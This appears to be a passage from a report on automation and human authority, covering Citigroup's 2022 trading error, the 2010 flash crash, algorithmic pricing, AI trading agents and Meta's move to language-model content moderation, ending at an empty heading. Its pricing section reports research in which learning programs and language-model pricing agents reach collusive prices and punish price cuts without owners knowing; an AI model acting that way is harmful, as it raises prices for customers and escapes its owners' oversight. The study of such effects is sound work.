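The trader dismissed the soft warnings, but the hard limits cancelled any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares without anyone having to notice the typing error. The limits applied to each order separately and removed only 58 of the 349, but those were the largest orders and made up 56% of the basket's value.

The FCA traced the rest of the money as follows.

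| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits cancelled the largest orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Order management system sent on the rest | 291 | $196 billion |
| Trading system did not accept some of these | 7 | $7 billion |
| Execution algorithm received the remainder | 284 | $189 billion |
| Later controls suspended orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
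| Orders stayed open until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The FCA says that $189 billion of orders reached the algorithm and that controls blocked $255 billion. The Prudential Regulation Authority's higher figure, $196 billion, is the value of the orders generated in CitiSmart, the bank's electronic trading system. It includes seven orders, worth $7 billion in total, that never entered the algorithm because data were missing or a market was closed for the holiday.

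According to the FCA, either of two hard limits that Citigroup lacked in London would have cancelled the entire basket. The first was a limit on a basket's total value. The bank's Delta 1 desk in New York had used one since May 2013, and it stood at $4 billion in 2022, but the bank had still not installed one for London. The second was a limit that compared each order with the usual daily trading in that share, although Citigroup did apply one to orders that bypassed the algorithm.

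The London desk therefore depended on the trader's attention partly because of what managers had left out of the software. The people who chose the limits influenced the outcome more than the trader did, even though they were not involved that morning.

Within eleven days of the error, Citigroup added both missing limits and cut the maximum for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. These changes would stop another $444 billion basket but would be less useful against a smaller mistake. The new limit on a basket is $4 billion, about 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so someone who entered $1 billion instead of $58 million could stay below it. Such an order, spread across 349 shares, might also pass the limits on single shares. A much lower hard limit would catch more mistakes, but it would also block legitimate large orders, which is presumably why the bank used a soft limit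 at $100 million. Fixed limits can therefore stop the worst errors, but for a wide range of orders below them, only a person can tell a mistake from an unusual but genuine order.

### Fourteen minutes of selling

The algorithm started at 08:56:40 and worked as Citigroup expected, unlike the software at the American firm Knight Capital, which malfunctioned in 2012. It scheduled the sales over the rest of the day, following the VWAP strategy, and sent the first child orders to exchanges in 13 countries. Within five minutes an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close.

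Four automatic controls suspended 242 orders during the selling. One of them halted sales of a share whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. The bank first set the threshold at 5%. In March 2020 the electronic execution desk, which mainly handled clients' orders, raised it to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the new figure for more than two years. On the day of the error this control suspended eight orders, worth $2.4 billion, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%.

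The Algorithmic Service Desk normally monitored orders from the bank's own traders, but its staff were on leave, and at 08:48 it had handed its duties to the electronic execution desk. Within six seconds of the algorithm's start, that desk's screen received 284 alerts, each for an order of more than $25 million. The desk did not pass them on. Its staff were answering clients who asked why the market was falling. They telephoned other desks and searched the news for the cause, and did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup.

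The other team monitored all of the bank's electronic trading for signs of disorder. Its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it should have examined. The team emailed the covering desk about the remaining eight at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the selling ended. It received no answer and followed up four hours later.

Stephenson Harwood's *All fingers and thumbs*, a law firm's account of the case, adds that the monitoring desk was understaffed and that one position had been vacant for a year, despite the bank's efforts to fill it. The shortage directly reduced human authority over the trading, because it left fewer people to intervene and did not slow the software.

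The trader found the error by chance at 09:07, when checking the bank's risk system to see whether a junior colleague had correctly recorded the client's trade. The system should have shown a $1.075 billion position that would gain if share prices rose. Instead, it showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, growing quickly and concentrated in European shares. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it.

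By the time the order was cancelled, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount but less than 1% of the orders it had received. The proportion was small partly because of the suspensions and partly because an algorithm that spreads its sales over a day sells little in the first 15 minutes. The override switch was useful because the algorithm was selling slowly. If the trader had picked a strategy that sold as fast as buyers appeared, cancelling at the same time might have prevented much less of the selling.

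The error cost Citigroup $48 million. In May 2024 the FCA fined the bank £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million.

### Who had been checking the controls

The case offers mixed evidence for taking people out of the process. The trader made the original mistake and made it worse by approving it, while some of the software's limits worked. But a person also noticed the error before any monitoring team did, and the limits failed wherever people had neglected them.

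An internal Citigroup audit in August 2020 found that managers in Europe did not monitor how often traders overrode soft limits, or whether they were right to do so. A compliance review repeated the finding that October. The bank could not tell whether its warnings were stopping errors or traders were simply clicking through them.

Traders sometimes controlled the limits as well. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum trade size in a system that quoted prices to clients. At least 31 raised the limit. Bank policy required a risk committee to approve them, but the traders did not know this. In practice, these traders had more authority over the software than the rules gave them, which is the reverse of the situation at Cigna.

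Automatic controls can also fail without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup's engineers switched off a duplicate check, and a bug switched off several others with it. In May 2022 a single client order began to generate about 600 new orders a second. The disabled controls raised no alarm, so the bank's monitors saw nothing unusual, and the exchange discovered the problem at 14:27. An engineering team got permission from the execution desk and cancelled the client order by hand. By the time they finished, at 14:45, the system had created more than a million new orders.

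A person had to stop both runaway orders, and both times the alarm came from outside the teams responsible for raising it. The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that Citigroup tested its systems individually but not how an order moved through all of them. Each team could therefore believe that another part of the process would catch a mistake.

The public record is biased toward failures because regulators investigate orders that go wrong. A trader who reads a warning and cancels a bad order leaves no public trace, and since Citigroup did not monitor overrides, even the bank may not have known how often this happened. The case is good evidence that approval can fail completely, but it does not show how often approval fails or how many errors would reach the market without it.

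### AI agents and traders in 2026

A VWAP algorithm follows a schedule its designers specified. An AI agent could take over the choices the Citigroup trader still had: what to sell, how much, and by which strategy. Few firms seem to have gone that far. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026).

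Her evidence came from *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that develops standards for trading between large institutions. Lambert (2026), in *AI in Markets*, summarizes its conclusion that firms had built AI into more of their processes, but that it did not yet act on its own in dealings with the market. The FMSB said the use of more advanced AI in these markets was at a relatively early stage.

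Surveys find AI in use at many firms. *AI is Growing on Buy-Side Equity Trading Desks* (Markets Media, 2025) reports a North American survey in which 15% of traders at investment institutions already used in-house AI in executing trades, and another quarter planned to within a year. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports another survey in which nearly half of firms regularly used generative AI by 27 November 2026. The surveys asked different groups about different tools, so they do not measure a trend, but they suggest that a firm can adopt AI widely without letting it trade unsupervised.

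Many traders expect to keep their jobs for some time, citing the risk of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*). At a conference in Boston, bond traders at several large investment firms argued that their obligations to clients must limit how far a desk automates (Barnes, 2026, *FILS US 2026*). An investment manager has to act in a client's interest and would still have to answer for an agent's bad trade.

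Traders have an obvious interest in this forecast, and some of their employers are less sure of it. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, a senior markets executive asks whether a firm would soon rather have ten traders, or eight AI agents supervised by one AI engineer and one risk manager. The second arrangement would cut ten human jobs to two. Executives at the German bank DekaBank and the fund manager BNP Paribas Asset Management named hedging, which the Citigroup trader was doing, among the tasks most suitable for automation.

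The risk manager in that example would have a harder task than the trader, because eight agents could produce far more proposals than one person could read. If each proposal opened an approval window, the manager would be tempted to respond with a single click, as the trader did when dismissing 646 warnings. Breeden said that relying on a person in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", and that firms might need more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements.

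Other officials have moved in the same direction. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consider it more important to keep overall accountability. This approach directs attention to the people who choose an agent's limits, and Citigroup's missing basket limit was a failure by those people. But accountability works slowly. The regulators fined Citigroup two years after the error, and the prospect of a fine had not led the bank to fix weaknesses that its own auditors had reported, so someone still has to be able to stop an agent when an error occurs.

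One firm's internal limits also cannot stop a fall that several firms' software causes together, as in the American "flash crash" of 2010. *AI in Capital Markets*, a report by the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, lists AI agents among the developments that widen the risks in high-speed markets. The Bank of England is experimenting with simulated trading agents alongside the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank. Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or halt trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

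She did not say who would operate such a switch. In May 2022 the trader took almost 14 minutes to stop the selling, while European shares had fallen 4% within five. If a person had to understand the problem before triggering a market-wide switch, it could easily come too late, so the switch would probably have to act automatically at a preset threshold. Authority would then lie with whoever set the threshold and decided when trading could resume, which might be an exchange or a public regulator. A trader whose orders were sound would have no way to override the halt.

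## Market outcomes that no firm chose: the 2010 flash crash and pricing algorithms

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in under five minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. The crash came from the way firms' trading programs reacted to one another, rather than from a single error like the Citigroup trader's typing mistake that caused a much smaller fall in 2022. Better limits inside the bank would have stopped that error. None of the firms involved in 2010 had chosen the crash, although each had chosen the goals of its own software and could switch it off.

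Shops that let software set their prices may produce a slower version of the same problem. In both settings, people can keep authority over their own firm's actions while nobody has authority over the combined result.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint reconstruction that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*. The staff had drawn on an early version of that paper, so the two accounts are not independent. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the derivatives trade publication FOW, summarizes more of the findings.

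Investors were already nervous that day that a European government might default. Much of the trading took place in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. By early afternoon, standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion to about $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It had once made a sale of similar size over five hours, partly by hand. This time it used only an algorithm, which set the amount to sell each minute by a simple rule:

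sales = 0.09 × total trading volume in the previous minute

The rule had no limit on price or time. Heavy trading usually means that there are many buyers and that a large sale will disturb the price less, which makes the rule look prudent, but volume also includes contracts that traders merely pass to one another.

High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, were the first to buy much of what the fund was selling. They avoid holding large positions, so after accumulating about 3,300 contracts, they sold some 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in the process. The fund's algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and the price fell about 3%.

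The feedback was strongest just before the low point. In 14 seconds the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the fund's rule, that much trading would lead it to sell about 2,400 more contracts, twelve times the number these traders had just added. Orders to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning.

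At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The pause is a safeguard against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price drops to a certain level. If such a chain would push the E-mini more than six index points, the computer halts trades but lets people enter, change or cancel orders, and then reopens with an auction. The price steadied after the pause and soon began to rise, but the fund's algorithm continued to sell until 2:51.

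Individual stocks fell furthest after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many firms' systems had shut down automatically because prices were moving so fast, and their staff had to work out whether the data were wrong or some disaster had happened. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could handle only a few stocks. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny each. Dealers had posted those quotes only to meet a formal requirement and never expected to honor them.

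| Participant | Its own goal | Effect on the joint result |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual fund company | Hedge its shares | Sold faster as volume rose |
| High-frequency traders | Profit from small price changes without holding much | Raised volume by passing contracts on |
| Arbitrageurs, who trade on price gaps between markets | Buy cheap futures and sell shares | Carried the fall from futures into shares |
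| Firms that usually buy and sell shares all day | Avoid trading on bad data | Withdrew, leaving few buyers |
| The E-mini's exchange | Prevent a cascade in its own market | Stopped the fall in futures but not in shares |

Firms that withdrew were using the kind of override switch that Citigroup's trader needed. Withdrawing was a sensible precaution for each firm, and the regulators' staff noted that one withdrawal might hardly matter. But when many firms withdrew at once, the market lost most of its buyers. A stronger switch inside every firm might therefore have made the crash worse.

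### Disputes over the cause

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credited the pause with letting buyers return but rejected the emphasis on the fund. It said the fund's orders were legitimate and made up less than 9% of trading while the algorithm was running. That share is close to what the algorithm was designed to produce, so it is weaker evidence of whether the market could absorb the sale than a comparison with lasting buyers. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who meant to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts net, including 35,000 from the fund, while those who meant to increase theirs bought about 50,000. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the combined holdings of the firms that trade in and out during the day never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to fill the gap of about 30,000.

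In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last available orders at each price ahead of slower participants. The version published in 2017 makes the narrower claim that these traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change when prices fell. If so, their software was behaving much as it had on the three previous days, and testing it in isolation would probably not have revealed the danger.

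Menkveld and Yueshen, in a different paper also called *The Flash Crash*, suggest that arbitrage between trading venues broke down, so a large seller could reach only the buyers on one venue. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, adds that the shares whose prices first stopped matching across venues were also the first to crash.

In 2015 the American government also blamed an individual, Navinder Sarao, for helping to start the crash with huge orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. Sarao traded from his parents' house near London. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

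The guilty plea does not settle that question. Gandel (2016), in *Man Facing 380 Years in Jail Probably Didn’t Cause the Flash Crash*, reports that Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) studied the day's trades by the millisecond and found it "highly unlikely" that his spoofing could have caused the crash or that he could have foreseen it. They thought any of millions of actions that day might have set off the fall.

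These accounts give different weights to the fund, the fast traders, the links between markets, and Sarao, but none describes anyone setting out to cause a crash. Sarao did try to mislead other traders, but he told investigators that he wanted to throw off high-frequency firms. Chilton (2010), then a commissioner of the futures regulator, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

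### Two sensible rules and a price neither owner picked

The same thing can happen with only two firms and no panic. Suppose two online shops sell the same kettle for about €20. Shop A has better reviews, so its owner sets its pricing software to charge 5% more than shop B. Shop B's owner wants to be slightly cheaper, so he sets his software to charge 2% less than shop A.

If B charges €20.00, A moves to €21.00. B then moves to €20.58, A to €21.61 and B to €21.18. Each full round multiplies B's price by

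1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029

The price rises by 2.9% a round and doubles after 25 rounds. If the programs update every hour, that takes about a day.

Suppose A's owner has also capped its price at €40 to guard against software errors. Prices stop rising when A reaches €40.00 and B reaches €39.20. Neither owner chose €40 as a good price for a kettle, and A's owner considered a price that high a sign of error.

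If A's owner had set a premium of 1% instead of 5%, the multiplier would have been 1.01 × 0.98, or about 0.99, and the price would have drifted down. Whether prices rise or fall depends on both owners' numbers, but each owner knows only their own. Either owner can intervene, but the effect may not last. If B's owner resets the price to €20 and leaves the rule in place, A's program moves to €21 and prices start rising again.

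Customers might refuse to pay €40, in which case the owners would soon notice. If enough customers still buy, both shops earn more than before and their owners have little reason to look into the price.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

The kettle rules push prices up by accident. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether programs could learn to keep prices high because doing so is profitable. They placed two simulated sellers in a market and gave each a program that could choose among 15 prices. The programs had no knowledge of the market, could not communicate, and were instructed only to seek profit over time.

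The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of how much profit will eventually follow from charging a price *a* in a situation *s*. Here the situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period. After each period the program updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × best Q(s′)]

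Here π is the profit just earned, and best Q(s′) is the highest estimate in the table for the new situation. The learning rate α determines how much a new result counts, and δ determines how much future profit counts. Suppose the entry for a particular price in the current situation is 5.00, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. If the seller charges that price and earns 0.30, and the best estimate for the next situation is 5.20, the new entry is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 4.94), or about 5.04. The program is then slightly more likely to charge that price again in the same situation.

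At first the programs choose prices at random, and over time they increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate. A price cut brings in customers immediately. But it also changes the input to the rival's program, and if that program has learned to respond with low prices, the first seller's later profits fall. The estimates in the table can reflect this later loss even though nobody programmed it in.

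Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If sellers would each earn 100 under competition and 150 in a perfect cartel, a profit gain of 80% means each earns 140. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across the settings tested. The programs responded to a price cut with a temporary price war and then gradually returned to higher prices. Collusion remained substantial with three or four sellers, though it weakened as the number of sellers grew.

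The researchers also tested whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn. They reduced the weight the programs gave to future profits (δ), which should remove the reason to cooperate. With δ at 0.35, the gain dropped from over 80% to 16%. The gain was also small when the programs could not remember past prices and so could not punish a price cut. In one setting examined more closely, each program ended up making the best possible response to the other in about half the runs, and the rest came close. These results are good evidence that the programs had learned a strategy, at least in that simulated market.

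### How far the results apply to real sellers

An obvious weakness is that the programs learned slowly, taking an average of 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting. That would be about 2,300 years for a shop that changed its price once a day, and over a year and a half for one that changed it every minute. Costs and customers would have to stay the same throughout, and the shop would lose money on random prices while the program learned. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open issue, although prices began to rise long before the programs settled.

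*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by Assad, Clark and colleagues, partly answers the objection with evidence from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Among apparent adopters, profit margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software, and only after about a year.

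That pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helped each station understand its own customers, because a station without rivals should have benefited too. The delay also suggests that learning took place. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software, and could not see whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or followed rules more like those of the two kettle shops.

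Language models do not need the long training that older pricing programs require. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) identifies slow learning and the risk of exploitation by competitors as practical barriers for the older programs, and notes that language models can work in many settings from written instructions. Experiments with language models are therefore shorter. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), pairs of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o ran for 300 rounds rather than hundreds of thousands.

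An early experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on large language models reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Seemingly harmless phrases in the agents' instructions affected how far above that level prices went. The owner who writes those instructions may therefore strongly influence the market price without knowing it. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models and also found prices above the competitive level. For one model, this happened with both two and three sellers.

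Coordination may be harder when the agents differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) starts from the standard result that sellers can sustain high prices without an agreement only if they are patient enough. Suppose each earns 10 a period at the high price. A seller who undercuts earns 16 once and then 6 in every later period, because the rival retaliates. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if

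10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 6δ / (1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least 0.6. If one owner's agent has a δ of 0.9 and the other's has 0.5, the second will undercut and the high price will collapse. Laboratory tests that pair two copies of one model with identical instructions may therefore overstate the danger in a market where firms use different systems. They would be more realistic if most firms bought the same one.

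### Simulating a herd of AI investors

Central banks have a similar worry about finance. Breeden warned that AI agents that respond the same way to the same trigger could amplify price swings in stressed markets. Firms that had never communicated might all sell at once because their agents relied on the same model.

In June 2026, the Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's Bundesbank launched a joint experiment to study this risk. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language-model agents act as portfolio managers in an artificial market. The researchers compare how these agents and managers that follow fixed rules interpret information, divide their money among investments and respond to constraints. They also want to find out what makes the agents' decisions move together, whether stress amplifies the effect, and which interventions change it. BIS had no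 results to report at launch.

The comparison with rule-based agents matters because the flash crash showed that simple programs can also sell together. If the language-model agents herd no more than the rule-based ones, there is less reason to treat them as a new kind of risk. The simulation's results will also depend on how realistic its agents are, since an actual fund would add its own data and limits to any model it bought.

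In April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee did not yet see firms' use of agents as a threat to the whole financial system (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*).

Breeden also raised the possibility of building public policy objectives into the agents' goals. For example, a fund's agent might have to weigh its client's return against market stability. This would give the public some influence over the goals private firms set, but it might conflict with the fund's duty to its client.

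### Whether anyone lost authority

Markets produced results that nobody wanted long before trading was automated. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* attributes the crashes of 1929, 1987 and 2010 to large sales. Nobody chooses ordinary prices either. When many farmers sell wheat, none of them sets the market price, and buyers benefit. Auctions for online advertisements work on the same principle. If no firm ever controlled the joint result, automation cannot have taken that control away.

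This objection is largely right about the flash crash, but automation did remove some chances to intervene. A sale that had once taken five hours and some manual work was done in about 20 minutes, and the worst of the fall was over before most people could have found out what was happening. No one in the electronic E-mini market had the New York specialists' duty to keep trading orderly, so no one had to keep buying when prices fell. That duty had limits, since specialists did not prevent the 1987 crash.

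Pricing algorithms cause a clearer loss of decision authority, and it occurs inside the firm. Managers used to decide whether to undercut a rival or keep prices high, and those who formed a cartel had to agree to it. An owner who tells a program to maximize profit still sets the goal but hands that decision to the program, and may never learn that it has started to punish price cuts. Customers then pay more, though a court may find nobody who decided to charge them more. Calvano and colleagues point out that this kind of collusion would escape current competition policy, which typically targets explicit agreements.

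### What market-wide halts can restore

The five-second pause of 2010 is the best evidence that a collective override can work. It did not require anyone to understand the crash, and it applied to every trader at once, so no firm had to worry that its rivals would keep trading while it stopped. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended more such pauses in the 2014 version of their paper, followed by auctions to bring buyers and sellers back together. Prices began to rise after the pause, but a single case cannot show that they would have kept falling without it.

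A trading halt also has to cover the market where prices are falling. Share prices kept collapsing after the E-mini recovered, and the market-wide circuit breakers never triggered because the fall did not reach their thresholds. Within months, regulators and exchanges added five-minute halts for any large company's share that moved 10% in five minutes. Sudden swings still occurred. A post by Kirilenko and his coauthors on LSE's business blog cites a "flash rally" in American government bonds in October 2014.

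After trading closed on 6 May, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator used another collective override, cancelling more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. Someone who had sold at 59% below the earlier price got nothing back. Traders complained that the process was not transparent, and some said that uncertainty about cancellations had made them less willing to trade during the crash. A firm that bought shares at the bottom and resold them could have lost money if the exchange cancelled only the purchase.

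Halts and cancellations let exchanges and regulators interrupt a result, but not choose a better one. They also depend on a sudden movement that a computer can recognize, so two petrol stations whose programs have gradually learned to charge more would never set off a circuit breaker. In the simulated market, Calvano and colleagues could calculate the competitive price and see that the programs were charging more. A competition authority would have to estimate that price for real petrol, usually without access to the stations' software.

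## Content moderation at Meta in 2025 and 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, writes the rules for posts on both and can change them when it likes. In 2025 the company loosened those rules, and in 2026 it began to replace many of the people who applied them with large language models. These reviewers clearly lost work, but it is less clear how much decision authority they lost, because they had never chosen the rules.

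### Four jobs behind a removed post

Someone who posts a snowflake emoji, a price of $60 and the words "message me" may be selling cocaine, for which the snowflake is a common code, or a spare ski pass. Whether the post stays up depends on four separate jobs.

Policy staff write the rules, such as a ban on offering illegal drugs, and decide whether coded offers count. Engineers and other specialists then make each rule work across millions of posts. For a classifier, a program that scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule, they collect examples and choose the score at which the software acts. For a language model, they can also write the rule into a prompt and ask whether a post breaks it. A person or a program then has to decide whether a particular post with a snowflake in it is offering drugs. If the post comes down and the seller appeals, saying it offered a ski pass, somebody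 has to review the appeal.

Meta had long used AI to detect spam and abuse and also paid moderators from companies such as Accenture to review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its own experts will keep writing the policies and will train and evaluate the new models.

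| Job | Before | Since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Executives and policy staff | Executives and policy staff |
| Turning rules into software | Specialists at Meta, who trained classifiers | Specialists at Meta, who train and test language models |
| Deciding single posts | Classifiers, and reviewers at Meta and its contractors | Language models for a growing share of what reviewers did; people for the hardest cases |
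| Hearing appeals | Reviewers, and an outside board in a few cases | People for disabled accounts; unspecified for single posts; the same board in a few cases |

The Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta created to review disputed decisions, can overrule Meta on a single post but can only recommend changes to the rules. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company had answered 326 of the board's recommendations by the end of 2025 and had committed to carrying out 80% of them, or at least to exploring whether it could.

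### New rules in 2025, fewer reviewers in 2026

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its American fact-checking program, drop some restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender, and require its filters to be more confident before removing a post. Ortutay reported in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (2025) that Meta also loosened its rules on hate speech and that Zuckerberg called "recent elections" a catalyst. Company leadership made the decision, and reviewers had to apply the new rules whether or not they agreed with them.

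By August 2025, Meta had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). This was almost seven months before it announced that language models would take over more of the review. Mistakes can fall because a platform removes fewer posts, even if its judgment doesn't improve. A platform that removes 1,000 posts a day, 100 of them harmless, makes 100 mistakes. If it removes only 250, chosen no more carefully, it makes about 25 mistakes, or 75% fewer, but each removal is as likely to be wrong as before and more harmful posts may stay up.

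On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. It said it would deploy each system only after it had consistently performed better than existing methods. The company planned to keep some human reviewers, and described repetitive reviews of graphic content as better suited to machines.

In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over half of human review requests. Meta wanted AI to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The Financial Times's informants said that Meta hoped to save billions of dollars and put them toward AI. Meta denied that cost was the reason and cited better quality.

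The 90% in this plan referred to tasks in some categories, but some retellings applied it more broadly. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) applied it to content review in general, and to staff in the headline. Automating 90% of tasks in some categories need not displace anywhere near 90% of staff.

The number of moderation staff Meta reported for the European Union fell 23%, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next count, according to Social Media Today. The drop may have causes besides AI. Contractors were the most exposed to cuts, because Meta could end their jobs by letting a contract with their employer run out.

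*Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes Project OT, a plan that executives drew up in January 2026 to give much of the company's daily work to AI agents. They considered cutting many of Meta's in-house teams by as much as 60%, with waves of layoffs in May and November. Meta carried out the first wave on 20 May, cutting about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. The cuts included staff on the integrity teams, which deal with abuse of the platforms, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

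Zuckerberg had called off planning for the second wave the night before. Employees were by then in open revolt, and internal data suggested that the agents were not raising productivity as much as the company had hoped. Stan notes in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026) that Reuters could not establish which of these, if either, changed his mind. In July he told staff that agents had advanced more slowly over the previous four months than the company had expected, according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*.

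Meta kept automating moderation after the layoffs were cancelled, and the Financial Times published its report a month later. Reviewing posts may be easier for a language model than writing software or running a project. The two groups of workers also had different means of resisting. Meta's engineers were hard to replace and could protest on the company's internal network, while contract reviewers worked for other companies, often in other countries.

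### What Meta's accuracy figures can show

Meta says that in its latest tests, language models made 13% fewer mistakes on average than its most experienced reviewers and found 10% more violations. Those reviewers are a demanding standard if they had enough time for each post. But the percentages do not show how often the models or the reviewers were wrong, and an average can hide large differences between languages.

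Suppose 90% of the test posts are in widely spoken languages, where the models make 20% fewer mistakes than people. The other 10% are in smaller languages, where the models make 50% more. If people are equally accurate in both groups, the models' mistakes as a share of the human total are

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 1.50 = 0.87

This is a 13% improvement, even though users of the smaller languages would be much worse off. These numbers are invented, but Meta's published average would look the same.

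Meta also says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The 98% figure measures coverage, and a model can produce verdicts in a language while still misreading its slang or satire.

The early successes Meta announced in March were mostly in fraud, impersonation and sexual solicitation. One system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, while making over 60% fewer mistakes. In one case the AI stopped an account takeover by connecting a login from a new place, a changed password and profile edits, none of which would have looked suspicious alone. People largely agree on what is forbidden in such cases, and the difficulty is finding it. The results are weaker evidence of how well AI would judge a political joke, because reviewers can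 see the whole post and still disagree about what it means.

A better test of daily performance is precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct:

precision = correct actions ÷ all actions

In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to Meta figures quoted by Social Media Today. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of around 91% and 92% by the end of June 2026. The share of wrongful actions on Instagram therefore fell from as much as 13% to about 8% while language models took over much of the review, and Facebook's share hardly changed. These figures come from real enforcement rather than a test, and they are reasonable evidence that wrongful removals did not become more common overall.

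At Meta's scale, even a small error rate leaves many people with a grievance. Meta said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts and other items that people produced in a quarter. That could mean up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items. A global precision figure also combines languages such as Kurdish and English, and it excludes harmful posts that were never removed.

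For some types of violating content, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to that content. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to language models. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to world events. Both explanations are plausible, but Meta has not published anything that would let an outsider check them.

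All of these figures depend on who labels the samples. Meta's *Precision* explains that people label the samples for the precision figure, and that two of them may review the same item, with a third breaking any tie. In late 2025, nudity on Instagram appeared to increase because Meta had improved its reviewers' training, which changed how they labeled the samples. In March 2026, the company said it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If the labeling model and the moderation model misinterpret the same slang, the mistake will not appear in the statistics.

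### What employees and outside groups reported

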